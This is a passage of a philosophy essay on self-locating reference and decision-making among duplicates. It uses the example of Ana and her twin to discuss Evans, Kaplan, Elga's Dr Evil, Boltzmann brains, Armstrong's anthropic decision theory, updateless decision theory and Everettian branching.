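| Rule for "I" | refers to the speaker | refers to the speaker |
| What "I" refers to | Ana | the twin |
| What would achieve the goal | Ana's store is full | the twin's store is full |

Kaplan also uses a pair of twins called Castor and Pollux. Experimenters raise them under identical conditions and correct their brains whenever they begin to diverge. Each sincerely says that his brother was born before him. Their psychological states are the same, yet one belief is true and the other false. One twin is older, so their world isn't symmetrical, but the age difference has no effect on their psychological states.

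Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who believes he is Hume, is similar. Lewis took it up and concluded that whatever explains the two men's behaviour must be something they share. Character, in Kaplan's sense, fits this role. Ana and her twin both think "I must fill my store", and both pick up a sack and walk to the nearest door. We can explain their walking without knowing which woman is which, but we need to know that to judge whether either has succeeded. On the morning after the strangers' visit, the shared thought still explains why each carries grain to the store beside her bed, while the different referents explain why neither is filling the store she bought.

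Each woman can think "I" without first being able to distinguish herself from everyone else. Smith (2004), in *On Knowing Which Thing I Am*, argues that this ability isn't necessary for self-consciousness, although Strawson and Gareth Evans favoured a requirement of this kind. The symmetrical world supports Smith, because Ana can think that she is hungry even though she has no qualitative description of herself that would exclude her twin.

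### Evans's two steel balls

Goals usually outlast the moment of pointing. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans considers a man who sees a whirling steel ball and later sees another that he can't distinguish from it. The man completely forgets the first occasion but remembers the second clearly, and he doesn't know that there were two balls. Relying only on his memory, he now thinks "that ball was spinning very fast". Evans holds that it only seems to the man that he is thinking about a particular ball, though most people would say that he is thinking of the ball he remembers.

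Evans relies on what he calls Russell's Principle, that to think about an object a person must be able to distinguish it from all other things. He contrasts this with the Photograph Model, on which a thought is about whatever caused it in the right way, just as a photograph is of whatever was in front of the camera. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, explains that for Evans this kind of thought requires a causal link, but the link must also put the thinker in a position to find the object. The man with the memory couldn't find his ball, or tell which of the two it was if someone showed him both.

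Hilary Putnam reviewed the book in the London Review of Books in 1983 and found none of this convincing. He objected that if he saw an eagle fly past and at once forgot which way he had been looking, he couldn't locate the eagle, so on Evans's view he would never have had a thought about it. John McDowell, who edited the book after Evans's death, replied that Putnam had applied an account of objects in view to an object in memory. Putnam answered that an example in the present tense would have made the same point.

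Sainsbury's objection is more precise. Only one ball produced the memory, and that fact connects the man to that ball and not to the other. Evans assumes that the man wouldn't think of it as the ball his memory comes from, so Evans is demanding that the man also appreciate this fact. Sainsbury sees no justification for the demand. Putnam attributes a stricter view to Evans, on which even "whichever ball caused this memory" would only indicate how the man might come to know which ball it was.

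Sainsbury seems right about what the thought refers to, but Evans's requirement matters more for action. If the man wants to buy "that ball" and finds both balls in a shop, his goal has a definite object, but he can't tell which ball to buy.

### Naming a square root of −1

Mathematicians constantly use a name that raises the same problem as "Castor". The number i is a square root of −1, but −i is a square root of −1 too. Consider the operation that replaces i with −i everywhere, so that a + bi becomes a − bi. It leaves the real numbers alone and obviously preserves sums. It also preserves products, as these two lines show:

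(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

(a − bi)(c − di) = (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i

The operation is therefore a symmetry of the complex numbers, so i and −i are in the same orbit. Any description of i in terms of the real numbers, addition and multiplication also fits −i. Textbooks draw i above the real line, but whoever drew the diagram had to choose which root to put there.

Brandom (1996), in *The Significance of Complex Numbers for Frege's Philosophy of Mathematics*, argued that this is a problem for Frege, who required a term for a number to refer to a definite object. Shapiro (2012), in *An "i" for an i*, proposed that "i" works like a letter introduced in the middle of a proof. Once we know that −1 has square roots, we say "let i be one of them". This resembles Adams's sober answer, except that mathematicians keep using the letter instead of discarding it at the end of a proof.

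In *Arbitrary Reference* (2012), Breckenridge and Magidor propose instead that saying "let i be one of them" gives "i" an ordinary referent. It refers to one root and not the other, although nobody could know which. By the argument about the twins' radio, people's usage can't determine which root "i" refers to, because the symmetry swaps the roots without changing anything about how people use the letter. Breckenridge and Magidor accept that two words could have the same use and different referents.

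Mathematicians can leave open which square root of −1 "i" refers to, because their results don't depend on it. Physicists often write an oscillation as e^(−iωt), while electrical engineers often write it as e^(jωt), and replacing i with −j turns one set of formulas into the other. For all anyone can tell, the two professions use their letters for different roots. Ana can't leave open what her words refer to, because it matters to her which store ends up full.

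### Writing down the goal

Suppose the two valleys have matched perfectly until this evening, when grain arrives by chance at one store or both. The table gives Ana's score for each way of writing her goal, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Here "Castor" names a store.

| Goal | Only Ana's store fills | Only the twin's fills | Both fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The red store by the river is full" (Russell) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
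| "The red store by the river is full" (Strawson) | no score | no score | no score |
| "Castor is full", with the name as a variable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Castor is full", with an arbitrary referent | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| "Castor is full", with the name Ana's village gave her store | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "This store is full", with Ana's hand on it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The description fails because there are two red stores by rivers. On Russell's theory, "the red store is full" implies that there is exactly one such store, so the sentence is false however much grain arrives. In *On Referring* (1950), Strawson argued that when a phrase with "the" has nothing suitable to refer to, the speaker says nothing true or false. On that view, the goal has no score. Ana could switch to "a red store" or "every red store", which would give her a usable goal but wouldn't favour her own store. A description still has the advantage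 that anyone can read it anywhere, and Ana could follow it even if she lost her memory.

If "Castor" refers arbitrarily, exactly one store is Castor, but Ana has no evidence about which one it is. The score of ½ is an expected value, and she can be sure of success only if both stores fill. Nobody would choose such a goal, though it is the best an outsider could write for her using a name.

A name that Ana's village gave to the store works much better. Names can work even for people who know very little about what they name. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist can still refer to him by name. *Identifying Knowledge and Communication* (de Lima, 2006) discusses Donnellan's objection to Strawson that a name keeps its bearer even when the descriptions people associate with it are false. But the referent then depends on a chain of past uses that Ana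 may be unable to check.

Evans describes how such a chain can go wrong. A baby christened Jack has a cot marked "Jack", and someone puts another baby in it by mistake. Everyone then calls the second baby Jack. Evans concludes that the same name now refers to the second baby. Sainsbury says the adults have unwittingly introduced a new name that sounds like the old one. Either way, parents who had resolved to look after Jack now look after a different child.

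A live link, such as a hand on the wall or a clear view, requires no description or history. But it lasts only as long as the contact does, and it is hard to pass on to someone else. De Lima cites *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a boy tells the cook that something is wrong with "that old dog down yonder". She can't see a dog, so she doesn't know which one he means. If Ana wrote "fill this store" in a letter that reached the other valley, a reader there would fill her twin's store.

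The link can also mislead the person who has it. Grush discusses John Campbell's example in which someone sees a tomato in an angled mirror, and it appears to be where an identical tomato really is. Grush argues that Evans can accept that she is thinking about the reflected tomato, as long as she can discover where it is. Until she does, she will pick up the other tomato when she reaches for "that tomato".

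On the morning after the strangers' visit, the three ways of writing Ana's goal differ in what they refer to. Her description still fits both stores. "This store" refers to the one beside her bed, which her twin bought. If she uses "Castor" as she did the day before, it refers to the store in the other valley, but the sign on the nearest door has the same name. If she starts using the name as her new neighbours do, it will gradually come to refer to her twin's store without her noticing.

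## Copies in matching rooms: what a selfish agent should choose

Ana can refer to herself by saying "I" in her duplicated valley, but that doesn't tell her what to do when an exact copy of her is making the same choice at the same moment. Suppose she wants grain for herself and doesn't care how much her twin gets. Her selfishness makes little difference in a perfectly symmetrical world, because neither twin can ever get more than the other.

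### When "mine" is half of "ours"

Ana and her twin sit in matching rooms with matching buttons, and a machine delivers sacks of grain according to what they press. A half-turn swaps the two women and leaves the whole history of their world unchanged. Let x be the number of sacks Ana gets and y the number her twin gets. In any outcome that can come about:

x = y, because the half-turn carries Ana's sacks to her twin and leaves the outcome as it was.

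Therefore x = (x + y)/2.

While the symmetry lasts, Ana and her twin get the same payoff, so Ana's payoff is half their total in every outcome that can happen. Halving a score doesn't change how outcomes or gambles rank, so a selfish Ana ranks everything that can happen exactly as a generous Ana would. The selfish and generous Anas would disagree about an outcome in which Ana gets ten sacks and her twin gets none, but the symmetry rules that out.

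Choosing at random doesn't let either twin expect to do better than the other. If each tosses her own coin, the results may differ and break the symmetry. But before the toss, both have the same chance of every prize, so Ana's expected payoff is still half the expected total. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, likewise notes that identical agents who follow the same strategy can't expect to gain at each other's expense.

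Whether the selfish and generous Anas also press the same button depends on how they reason. Suppose pressing Give takes one sack from the woman who presses it and sends three to the other room, while pressing Keep does nothing. If both give, each ends up two sacks ahead. A follower of causal decision theory considers only the effects of her own act. If she is selfish, she presses Keep because giving loses her a sack whatever her twin does, and her twin does the same. A follower of evidential decision theory also considers what her act is evidence of. If she presses Give, she can be sure that her twin is pressing it too, so she gives.

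The causal reasoner compares "we both give" with "I keep and she gives", but the second outcome can't happen. The equation settles Ana's choice only if she limits herself to outcomes that can happen. The examples that follow assume she does, except where they mention causal decision theory.

### Six each, or ten and nothing

In the earlier example where the rooms match only on the inside, room 1 is above a bakery and room 2 is above a bank, so no symmetry swaps them. The two copies of Ana still see the same things and press the same button, but they needn't receive the same amount. The machine responds only to the button pressed in room 1, and both copies know this.

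| Both press | Room 1 gets | Room 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Right | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Let p be a copy's probability of being in room 1. If she is selfish, Left is worth 6 to her and Right is worth 10p, so she should press Right only if p is more than 0.6. If p is one half, Right is worth 5 and she should press Left.

Suppose a number lights up on each wall before they press. The copy who sees "1" now compares 10 from Right with 6 from Left and presses Right. The copy who sees "2" would prefer Left, but her button does nothing. Copies who want the largest total press Left with or without the numbers, because Left gives a total of 12 and Right gives 10.

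The selfish copy in room 1 has reversed her choice after learning which inhabitant she is, though she has learned nothing about the world as a whole. One of Lewis's two gods would learn the same kind of thing if he found out which mountain he lives on.

Selfish copies have a reason to avoid seeing their room numbers. If the walls light up, one copy gets ten sacks and the other gets none, so a copy who doesn't yet know her room expects 5. If the walls stay blank, she gets 6. Each copy would therefore give up as much as one sack beforehand to keep both walls blank. A causal decision theorist avoids the reversal but still expects only 5 sacks. Her button matters only if she is in room 1, where Right gets her more, so she presses Right from the start.

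### Dr Evil and the equal-probability rule

The choice between Left and Right depends on p, and the best-known argument for setting p at one half is in Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr Evil is in an impregnable battle station on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made an exact duplicate of him, called Dup, who is in a replica of the station reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr Evil doesn't care about Dup, but he can't tell whether he is Dup, and Elga concludes that he ought to surrender.

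Under Elga's rule, two centred worlds deserve equal probability if they belong to the same possible world and feel the same from the inside. Elga restricts the rule to a single possible world because he thinks it would be absurd to treat being yourself in the actual world as no more likely than being a brain in a vat in some other possible world.

To defend the rule, Elga describes a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and make a duplicate of him however it lands. Both men then wake in the same state of mind. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think:

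1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. It is still 10% on the supposition that he is Al.
3. It is still 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Write HA for "heads and I am Al", TD for "tails and I am the duplicate", and so on. Claims 2 and 3 imply

P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TA)] = P(HA) / [P(HA) + P(TD)]

so P(TA) = P(TD). Tails has a probability of 90%, so each of these is 45%. By claim 2, P(HA) is a ninth of P(TA), or 5%, which leaves 5% for HD. Al should therefore give a probability of one half to being Al.

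Elga supports Claim 3, the controversial one, with a variant in which the researchers wake Al if the coin lands heads and the duplicate if it lands tails, leaving the other man in a coma. Elga thinks that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, because he knows that someone was bound to wake in just this state. Yet if he could trust his memory of being Al, he could conclude that the coin had landed heads, and so could the duplicate.

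Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) object that this is circular, because Elga's claim about the coma case is justified only if we already accept the equal-probability rule. A short calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose that Al's probability of being Al, when both men wake, is q. In the coma case, his probability of heads should then be

0.1q / [0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)]

This equals 10% only if q is one half. If q is 0.9, it is 50%. Someone who thinks that memory favours being Al will accept that answer, so the coma case won't persuade him. It does show him an unwelcome consequence of his view, which is that waking up counts as strong evidence about a coin toss.

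Elga admits he is uncomfortable with one consequence of the rule. Dr Evil could protect himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as he is and facing torture if it surrenders. He should then think he is probably one of them, so he should not surrender. The force could respond with thousands of its own brains, and he with millions. Adding a room has a similar effect in the grain example. If a third room has the same payoffs as room 1, the probability of being in a room of that kind rises to two thirds. Right is then worth about 6.7 to a selfish copy, so she should switch to it.

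### Builes and Weatherson on the rule

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) argues that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty by treating ignorance of the chances as knowledge that they are equal. He also objects to Elga's conception of evidence. If seeing your hands makes it part of your evidence that you have hands, you can rule out being a handless brain in a vat, however similar its experiences are to yours.

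In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes (2024) answers the point about evidence by applying the rule only to centred worlds that a person's evidence leaves open, whatever the right account of evidence is. In reply to the charge about uncertainty, Builes considers using a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Any particular range, such as 0.317 to 0.753, seems arbitrary. The least arbitrary is 0 to 1, but on standard accounts someone with that range is no more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that she is in room 1. That range wouldn't help Ana's copies either, since it puts the value of Right anywhere from 0 to 10.

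Builes also gives two arguments for the rule. First, we often prefer one theory to another because it is simpler or explains more, but two centred worlds in the same world differ only in who one is. Someone occupies each position in either case, so neither is the better theory. Second, if the copies departed from equal probability, they would have to disagree. Suppose a torturer is about to visit room 2 and each copy is fairly confident that she is in room 1. Each then thinks that she is probably safe and the other probably isn't, although they have the same evidence and know it.

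How widely the rule applies may depend on the nature of time. Builes imagines one room today, labelled "1" on the outside, and two rooms tomorrow, labelled "1" and "2". Each contains a copy who can't tell which room she is in. Someone who thinks that past, present and future are equally real should treat all three positions alike, so her probability of being in the room labelled "2" is one third. A presentist, who thinks that only the present exists, needn't treat positions on different days alike. She might give one half to each day and so one quarter to the room labelled "2". If a copy who finds the two views equally likely walks out and sees a "2", her probability that all times are real should rise from one half to four sevenths. Builes accepts this result, though few people would expect a room's label to be evidence about the nature of time.

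### Boltzmann brains

A problem in cosmology has made the dispute over the rule more urgent. In some models that physicists take seriously, the universe lasts so long that drifting particles occasionally form a conscious brain by chance. These Boltzmann brains would exist only briefly, but those with exactly your present experiences would vastly outnumber the ordinary people who have them. If you accept both such a model and the equal-probability rule, you should conclude that you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

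The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that these theories are "cognitively unstable", meaning that they can't be both true and justifiably believed. If you are a Boltzmann brain, chance produced your memories of astronomy, so you have no reason to trust the theory that led you to think you are one.

In *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, Elga (2025) argues that the instability is an illusion. Suppose you swallow what you think is an aspirin and then read on the bottle that the pill is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you were certain beforehand that only Labelscramble could make you see such a label, then seeing it proves that you took the drug, even though the drug means you can't trust what you read. An experience can be evidence both that your eyesight is unreliable and that it happens to be right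 this time.

Elga argues that if you reject the equal-probability rule, you can believe both that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains and that you are an ordinary person. The rule prevents you from being confident of both, but you needn't conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain. Chance could give a brain almost any jumble of sensations, so an orderly experience like yours may be far more likely if you are a person in a small universe without such brains. Believing you live in that kind of universe would be stable, though it means rejecting what the astronomical evidence seems to support.

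Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, prefer to keep the astronomy and reject the rule. By Bayes' theorem,

P(brain | E) / P(person | E) = [P(brain) / P(person)] × [P(E | brain) / P(E | person)]

where E is all your evidence, "brain" means that you are a Boltzmann brain and "person" means that you are an ordinary observer. If the odds were 1 to 100 before you considered E, then E would have to be 100 times as likely for a brain as for a person to make them even. But E is less likely for a brain, because of the jumble. So the evidence can support the claim that the universe contains countless Boltzmann brains without supporting the claim that you are one.

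Dogramaci and Schoenfield also argued that the rule is absurd because it implies that no evidence could make it probable that most brains with your evidence are Boltzmann brains, even supposing you are an ordinary person who can look and see. In a 2026 draft with Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, they give up this case against the rule. They accept that two of their arguments had questionable assumptions and that the remaining one shows only that the rule leads to scepticism, which everyone already knew.

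### A coin-toss puzzle for biased probabilities

The draft *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, by Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, examines what could replace the rule. The main candidate is a bias against being deceived. Before considering any evidence, you give each massively deceived inhabitant of a world a lower probability of being you than each undeceived one, perhaps a tenth as high. The motivation is that many reasons for trusting your own experience don't extend to other people's. For example, you may have to trust your senses to inquire into anything, but you don't have to assume that your duplicates can trust theirs.

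The bias causes trouble with coin tosses. On Monday a person is in a green room and isn't deceived about its color. She dies that night, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a new person appears on Tuesday in a white room that looks green under green light, so she is deceived. If it lands tails, the new person appears in a room that really is green. Nobody else ever exists.

The coin is fair and has not yet been tossed on Monday, so heads and tails should be equally likely if it is Monday. The three undeceived positions then get equal probabilities, and the deceived one gets a tenth as much as each of them. Heads gets 1.1 shares and tails gets 2, so the probability of heads is about 35%. Dogramaci and colleagues consider two ways of bringing that probability back to one half.

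| | Heads, Monday | Heads, Tuesday (deceived) | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | I never exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow that I might not have existed | 10/40 | 1/40 | 10/40 | 10/40 | 9/40 |
| Take my existence for granted | 20/44 | 2/44 | 11/44 | 11/44 | 0 |

If you allow that you might never have existed, the probability of heads starts at one half, which includes the 9/40 chance that the coin lands heads and you never exist. Taking into account that you exist lowers it to 11/31, or about 35%, and learning that it is Monday brings it back to one half. If you instead take your existence for granted, the probability of heads starts at one half, but learning that it is Monday raises it to 20/31, or about 65%, even though nobody has tossed the coin yet.

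Defenders of equal probability face a similar choice when the number of copies depends on a coin toss. The bias against being deceived also causes trouble in everyday cases. Suppose you are about to open your eyes and know that the wall will look red, with a 1% chance that this is due to trick lighting. Once you open them, you are deceived if there is a trick, so your probability of a trick should drop to about 0.1%. Just looking would make you more confident that the lighting is normal, even though you already knew exactly what you would see. Dogramaci and colleagues don't resolve these problems and say they can't define "deceived" in a way that avoids them.

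This dispute affects Dr Evil more than Ana's copies. Dup wrongly believes that he is on the moon. If that counts as deception, and being deceived gets a tenth of the weight, Dr Evil's probability of being Dup is 1/11, and he might reasonably take the risk. Neither of Ana's copies is more deceived than the other, so even someone who applies this discount should give each room one half and press Left.

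### Three buttons and two vaccines

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, devised an example in which the probability of being in a certain room seems to be the wrong basis for a choice. Someone copies you while you sleep, and both of you wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. Exactly one of the vaccines works, and you have no idea which. You want at least one of you to receive it.

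| Both press | Chance that at least one of us is protected | Chance that I am protected |
|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ |
| B | ½ | ½ |
| C | 1 | ½ |

You should obviously press C. The example is a problem for the independence axiom, a standard assumption of expected utility theory. According to the axiom, you prefer X to Y if and only if you prefer a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise to the same gamble with Y in place of X. Let X be "I get vaccine A" and Y be "I get vaccine B". You are indifferent between them, so by the axiom you should also be indifferent between getting A for certain and an even gamble between A and B. If p can be the probability of being the original, button C is that gamble, yet you strongly prefer C to button A.

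Dai traces the problem to the value of "I get vaccine A", which here depends on what the other person gets. We could instead describe the outcome of button C as "one of us gets each vaccine". The axiom then holds, but C has the same outcome whichever person you are, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the decision.

The example therefore shows that we can't score each position separately when the goal concerns several positions at once. It doesn't refute the independence axiom for outcomes that describe the whole world. A selfish goal avoids the problem. As the last column shows, someone who cares only about her own protection is indifferent between all three buttons, as the axiom requires.

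### Armstrong's coupons

Armstrong's theory does not use probabilities of location. If a fair coin lands tails, a machine creates two identical women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, in separate matching rooms. If it lands heads, the machine creates only one of them, each equally likely. Each woman who wakes can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give tails a probability of one half or two thirds. Armstrong instead asks how much she should pay, and finds that the answer depends on whom she cares about.

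| What Beauty values | Heads, only Beauty exists (¼) | Heads, only Snow White exists (¼) | Tails, both exist (½) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's money, added up | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | £2/3 |
| Everyone's money, averaged | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |
| Her own money, "physically" selfish | −x | 0 | 1 − x | £2/3 |
| Her own money, "psychologically" selfish | −x | −x | 1 − x | £1/2 |

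For example, a Beauty who adds up everyone's money values buying at

¼(−x) + ¼(−x) + ½(2 − 2x) = 1 − (3/2)x

which is positive if the price is below £2/3. The two kinds of selfishness differ over the world in which only Snow White exists. A physically selfish Beauty doesn't care what happens there, because Snow White is someone else. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts any lone woman with her mind as herself.

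In the tails column, both kinds of selfish Beauty score half the shared total, as in the symmetrical rooms. Over the whole gamble, a physically selfish Beauty's expected score at any price is exactly half that of a Beauty who adds up everyone's money. A psychologically selfish Beauty behaves like one who averages that money. So when the number of copies can vary, a selfish Beauty needs to decide what counts as her before she can set a price.

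Armstrong compares selfish copies to two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Armstrong explains that such agents can still coordinate through a self-confirming linking, a restriction on their joint choices that comes true if both believe it. For example, "We will both press the same button" is a self-confirming linking if believing it leads both to do so. An agent who follows Anthropic Decision Theory accepts such linkings with anyone who would do the same, then maximises expected utility using only the ordinary probabilities of the coin.

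The prices for selfish copies are less well supported than the others. To derive them, Armstrong assumes that if two problems give each agent the same payoffs for the same joint choices, the agents should choose the same way in both. A causal decision theorist can object that this treats one woman's choice as if it depended on the other's. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would all benefit from adopting the assumption, but this makes it more like an agreement among them than something he has proved.

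### Choosing before knowing the room

Armstrong's theory is a version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation. The agent scores policies from the standpoint it had before observing anything. In the grain example, the policy only has to cover what to do on seeing "1", since the button in room 2 does nothing.

| Policy on seeing "1" | Resulting world | Our total | Room 1's payoff |
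|---|---|---|---|
| Press Left | 6 and 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Press Right | 10 and 0 | 10 | 10 |

An updateless agent can have either column as its utility function. It can care about everyone, or only about whoever is in room 1, as long as it has done so from the start. It can't have the selfish copy's goal, under which Left is worth 6 throughout, while Right is worth 5 when the wall is blank and 10 once the "1" appears. That goal needs a utility function defined on centred worlds, and an updateless agent's is defined only on whole worlds. Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) points out that updateless decision theory therefore assumes away values that change with location, although people seem to have them.

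Dai objects that such values aren't "reflectively consistent", meaning that an agent who has them would want to change them. Before the numbers light up, each copy expects 6 sacks if both can bind themselves to press Left, and 5 if they can't. If she could rewrite her goals, she would replace "as much as possible for me" with "half our total" to remove the temptation to switch. Armstrong similarly thinks that selfishness is unstable, because agents who can redefine it have a motive to. One commenter on Dai's post goes further, claiming that it is always sensible to commit yourself to caring about your copies and irrational not to. The commenter compares copies who disagree to a person whose impatience makes her plans for tomorrow conflict with what she wants when tomorrow comes.

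A defender of selfish values can answer that nobody in the example bound herself. The copy in room 1 now knows where she is, and by pressing Left she would give up four sacks to benefit someone she doesn't care about. She can agree that she would have accepted a binding promise a minute ago without agreeing that she should keep a promise she never made. Two strangers with conflicting interests may also do worse together than they could have, and we don't usually call either of them irrational for that.

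This answer is strongest if the number was already on the wall when she woke, because then there was never a time when she didn't know her room and would have benefited from making a promise. It is also hard to say how far back an updateless agent should go. If she should follow the plan she would have chosen before knowing her room, perhaps she should follow the plan she would have chosen before knowing that she was Ana, and give Ben's store the same weight as her own.

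The argument for rewriting goals is more convincing when a copy actually starts out not knowing which room she is in and can bind herself, but the result still depends on when she does so. If she fixes her goal while the wall is blank, she should choose "half our total" and press Left. If she waits until she has seen the "1", she can choose "as much as possible for whoever is in room 1". That goal no longer changes with her location, so an updateless agent can have it, and she will press Right.

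## A quantum measurement with two outcomes: which successor's resources are mine?

Ana's copies in the matching rooms were already two people when they pressed their buttons. If the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, a measurement with two outcomes also leaves two Anas, but she has to make her plans before the measurement, when there is, or seems to be, only one of her.

Suppose Ana sets a machine on Monday evening to measure an electron's spin overnight. If the result is "up", a green lamp comes on and the machine fills her store with grain. If it is "down", a red lamp comes on and the store stays empty. Ana's goal is "that my store be full tomorrow".

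### One woman on Monday, two on Tuesday

Physicists describe the electron with a quantum state, which can combine both results:

a|up⟩ + b|down⟩

The numbers a and b are the amplitudes of the two results, and |a|² and |b|² add up to 1. On the textbook account, only one result occurs, and by the Born rule it is up with probability |a|².

Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the equation for the electron also applies to the machine and to Ana. An electron that was definitely up would leave her seeing green, and one that was definitely down would leave her seeing red. The equation acts on each part of a combined state separately, so

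(a|up⟩ + b|down⟩)|Ana waiting⟩ → a|up⟩|Ana sees green⟩ + b|down⟩|Ana sees red⟩

Both results occur, and neither part contains an Ana who sees a blur of red and green. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (Wallace, 2026) explains that each part soon takes in the surrounding air, the neighbours and eventually the whole planet. Through this process, which physicists call decoherence, the two parts stop affecting each other. Each is then a branch, or world, whose weight is its squared amplitude, |a|² for green and |b|² for red.

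Rival theories change quantum mechanics so that only one result occurs. Wallace argues that no known rival reproduces much of what quantum mechanics successfully predicts, though many philosophers still reject branching. If branching happens, it happens constantly and not only in laboratories, because tiny differences, such as whether a cosmic ray hits a strand of DNA, can grow into different branches.

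On Tuesday, the meaning of "my store" is clear. Both women remember Monday and hold the deed, but each has a store in her own branch, and no grain can pass between branches. The phrase is harder to interpret on Monday, because Ana's history leads to both women. When strangers carried her to the other valley, her history determined which store was hers. Adams's dreamers were already two men before their dreams differed, whereas Ana may be only one woman until the measurement. Branches can also have unequal weights, which have no counterpart in the earlier cases of twins.

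### What "I" refers to before the split

In *Asymmetric personal identity*, Sider (2018) sets out the logical problem. If the red-lamp Ana had never existed, the green-lamp Ana would surely have been the same person as Monday's Ana, and it is hard to see how someone else's existence could change that. The same goes for the red-lamp Ana. But then both are identical to Monday's Ana and not to each other, which is impossible, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other. Parfit answered that the original person stops existing when she divides, but that this isn't bad for her, because each successor preserves what matters in survival. On his view, Ana's goal "that my store be full tomorrow" can't literally come true, so she would have to want something for her successors instead.

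Lewis proposed in 1976 that there are two people even before a split, because a person is a whole life and two lives can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch. Saunders and Wallace (2008), in *Branching and Uncertainty*, applied this idea to Everett's theory and concluded that people can't say in advance which branch is theirs, so they are uncertain about the outcome. *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019) notes that they went further than Lewis by giving the two people separate thoughts. On this view, when Ana says "I want to be rich tomorrow", two people who share a body are each expressing a wish, and only one of them will be rich.

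Each woman in the twin valleys could point to herself, but the two people here share a hand before the split, so pointing can't distinguish them. Marking a location in the world can't either, just as it couldn't distinguish Lewis's two cats in one place. *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2022) objects that before the split there is only one stage and one process of thinking. We can describe that process as two thoughts, but doing so doesn't make anyone uncertain.

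A second account uses temporal counterparts, which work like Lewis's counterparts in other possible worlds. "I" refers to the present stage of a life, and "I will be rich" is true if a suitably related later stage is rich. Greaves (2003) uses an account of this kind in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*. Ana will see green and she will see red, but never both at once. If she knows the quantum state, she has nothing to be uncertain about, because there is no further fact about which successor she will "really" be.

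On this account, Ana's goal is too easy to achieve. "My store will be full tomorrow" is true whether the green branch has a weight of one half or one in a billion. "My store will be empty tomorrow" is also true. So knowing that she will get what she wants no longer helps her choose between machines.

Sider adds that a later self can remember someone without fulfilling that person's hopes for their own future. In his example, Walter Mitty daydreams about fighting crime, and every night his body gets up and does so. The night-time Mitty remembers the days, but the daytime Mitty never remembers the nights. Sider judges that the night-time Mitty was the daytime Mitty, but that the daytime Mitty will not be the night-time one, so the daydreamer doesn't get his wish. *Asymmetric Personal Identity* argues that temporal counterparts allow this one-way relation and that Lewis's overlapping persons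 don't. Both of Ana's successors will remember her and, unlike Mitty, she can look forward to being either one.

In the third account, worlds don't split. Wilson (2012), in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics Without Branching Time*, describes each world as a complete history, and two histories may match until Monday night and differ afterwards. The mathematics uses the same symbols for the matching parts, which can stand for either one set of events that belongs to both worlds or two sets that are exactly alike. Wilson argues that the physics is consistent with both readings, and he prefers the second. On that reading, there are two Anas on Monday, each with her own body. Each wants her own store to be full but doesn't know which kind of world she is in.

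| Account | On Monday, "I" refers to | "I will be rich tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping persons | each of two women who share a body | true of one, false of the other |
| Temporal counterparts | Monday's stage of Ana | true, and so is "I will be poor tomorrow" |
| Separate worlds | one of two exact duplicates | true or false, but she can't know which |

Wallace suspects that splitting and overlapping may be two descriptions of one reality. *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016) similarly concludes that whether Ana is uncertain depends on which theory of personal identity we adopt. It would be awkward if her choice of machine also depended on that. Whichever account is right, she needs a way to weigh a full store in one branch against an empty store in the other.

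### Swapping the rewards

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that a rational person must do this by weight, and Wallace later refined the argument. Greaves identifies three groups of assumptions:

- Ana's preferences follow the ordinary rules of decision theory. For example, if she prefers one bet to a second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third.
- She is indifferent between two descriptions of the same physical process. Greaves calls this Physicality.
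- She doesn't care how the machine carries out a measurement, provided that the initial state, the quantity it measures and the rewards are the same. This is Measurement Neutrality.

Suppose the amplitudes a and b are both 1/√2. One machine fills the store if the electron is up, and another fills it if the electron is down.

1. The second machine could work by first flipping the electron, which turns up into down and down into up, and then filling the store on up. By Measurement Neutrality, Ana doesn't mind if it works this way.
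2. The flip turns (|up⟩ + |down⟩)/√2 into (|down⟩ + |up⟩)/√2, which is the same state. After the flip, the second machine is therefore doing exactly what the first machine does.
3. Ana must be indifferent between the machines.
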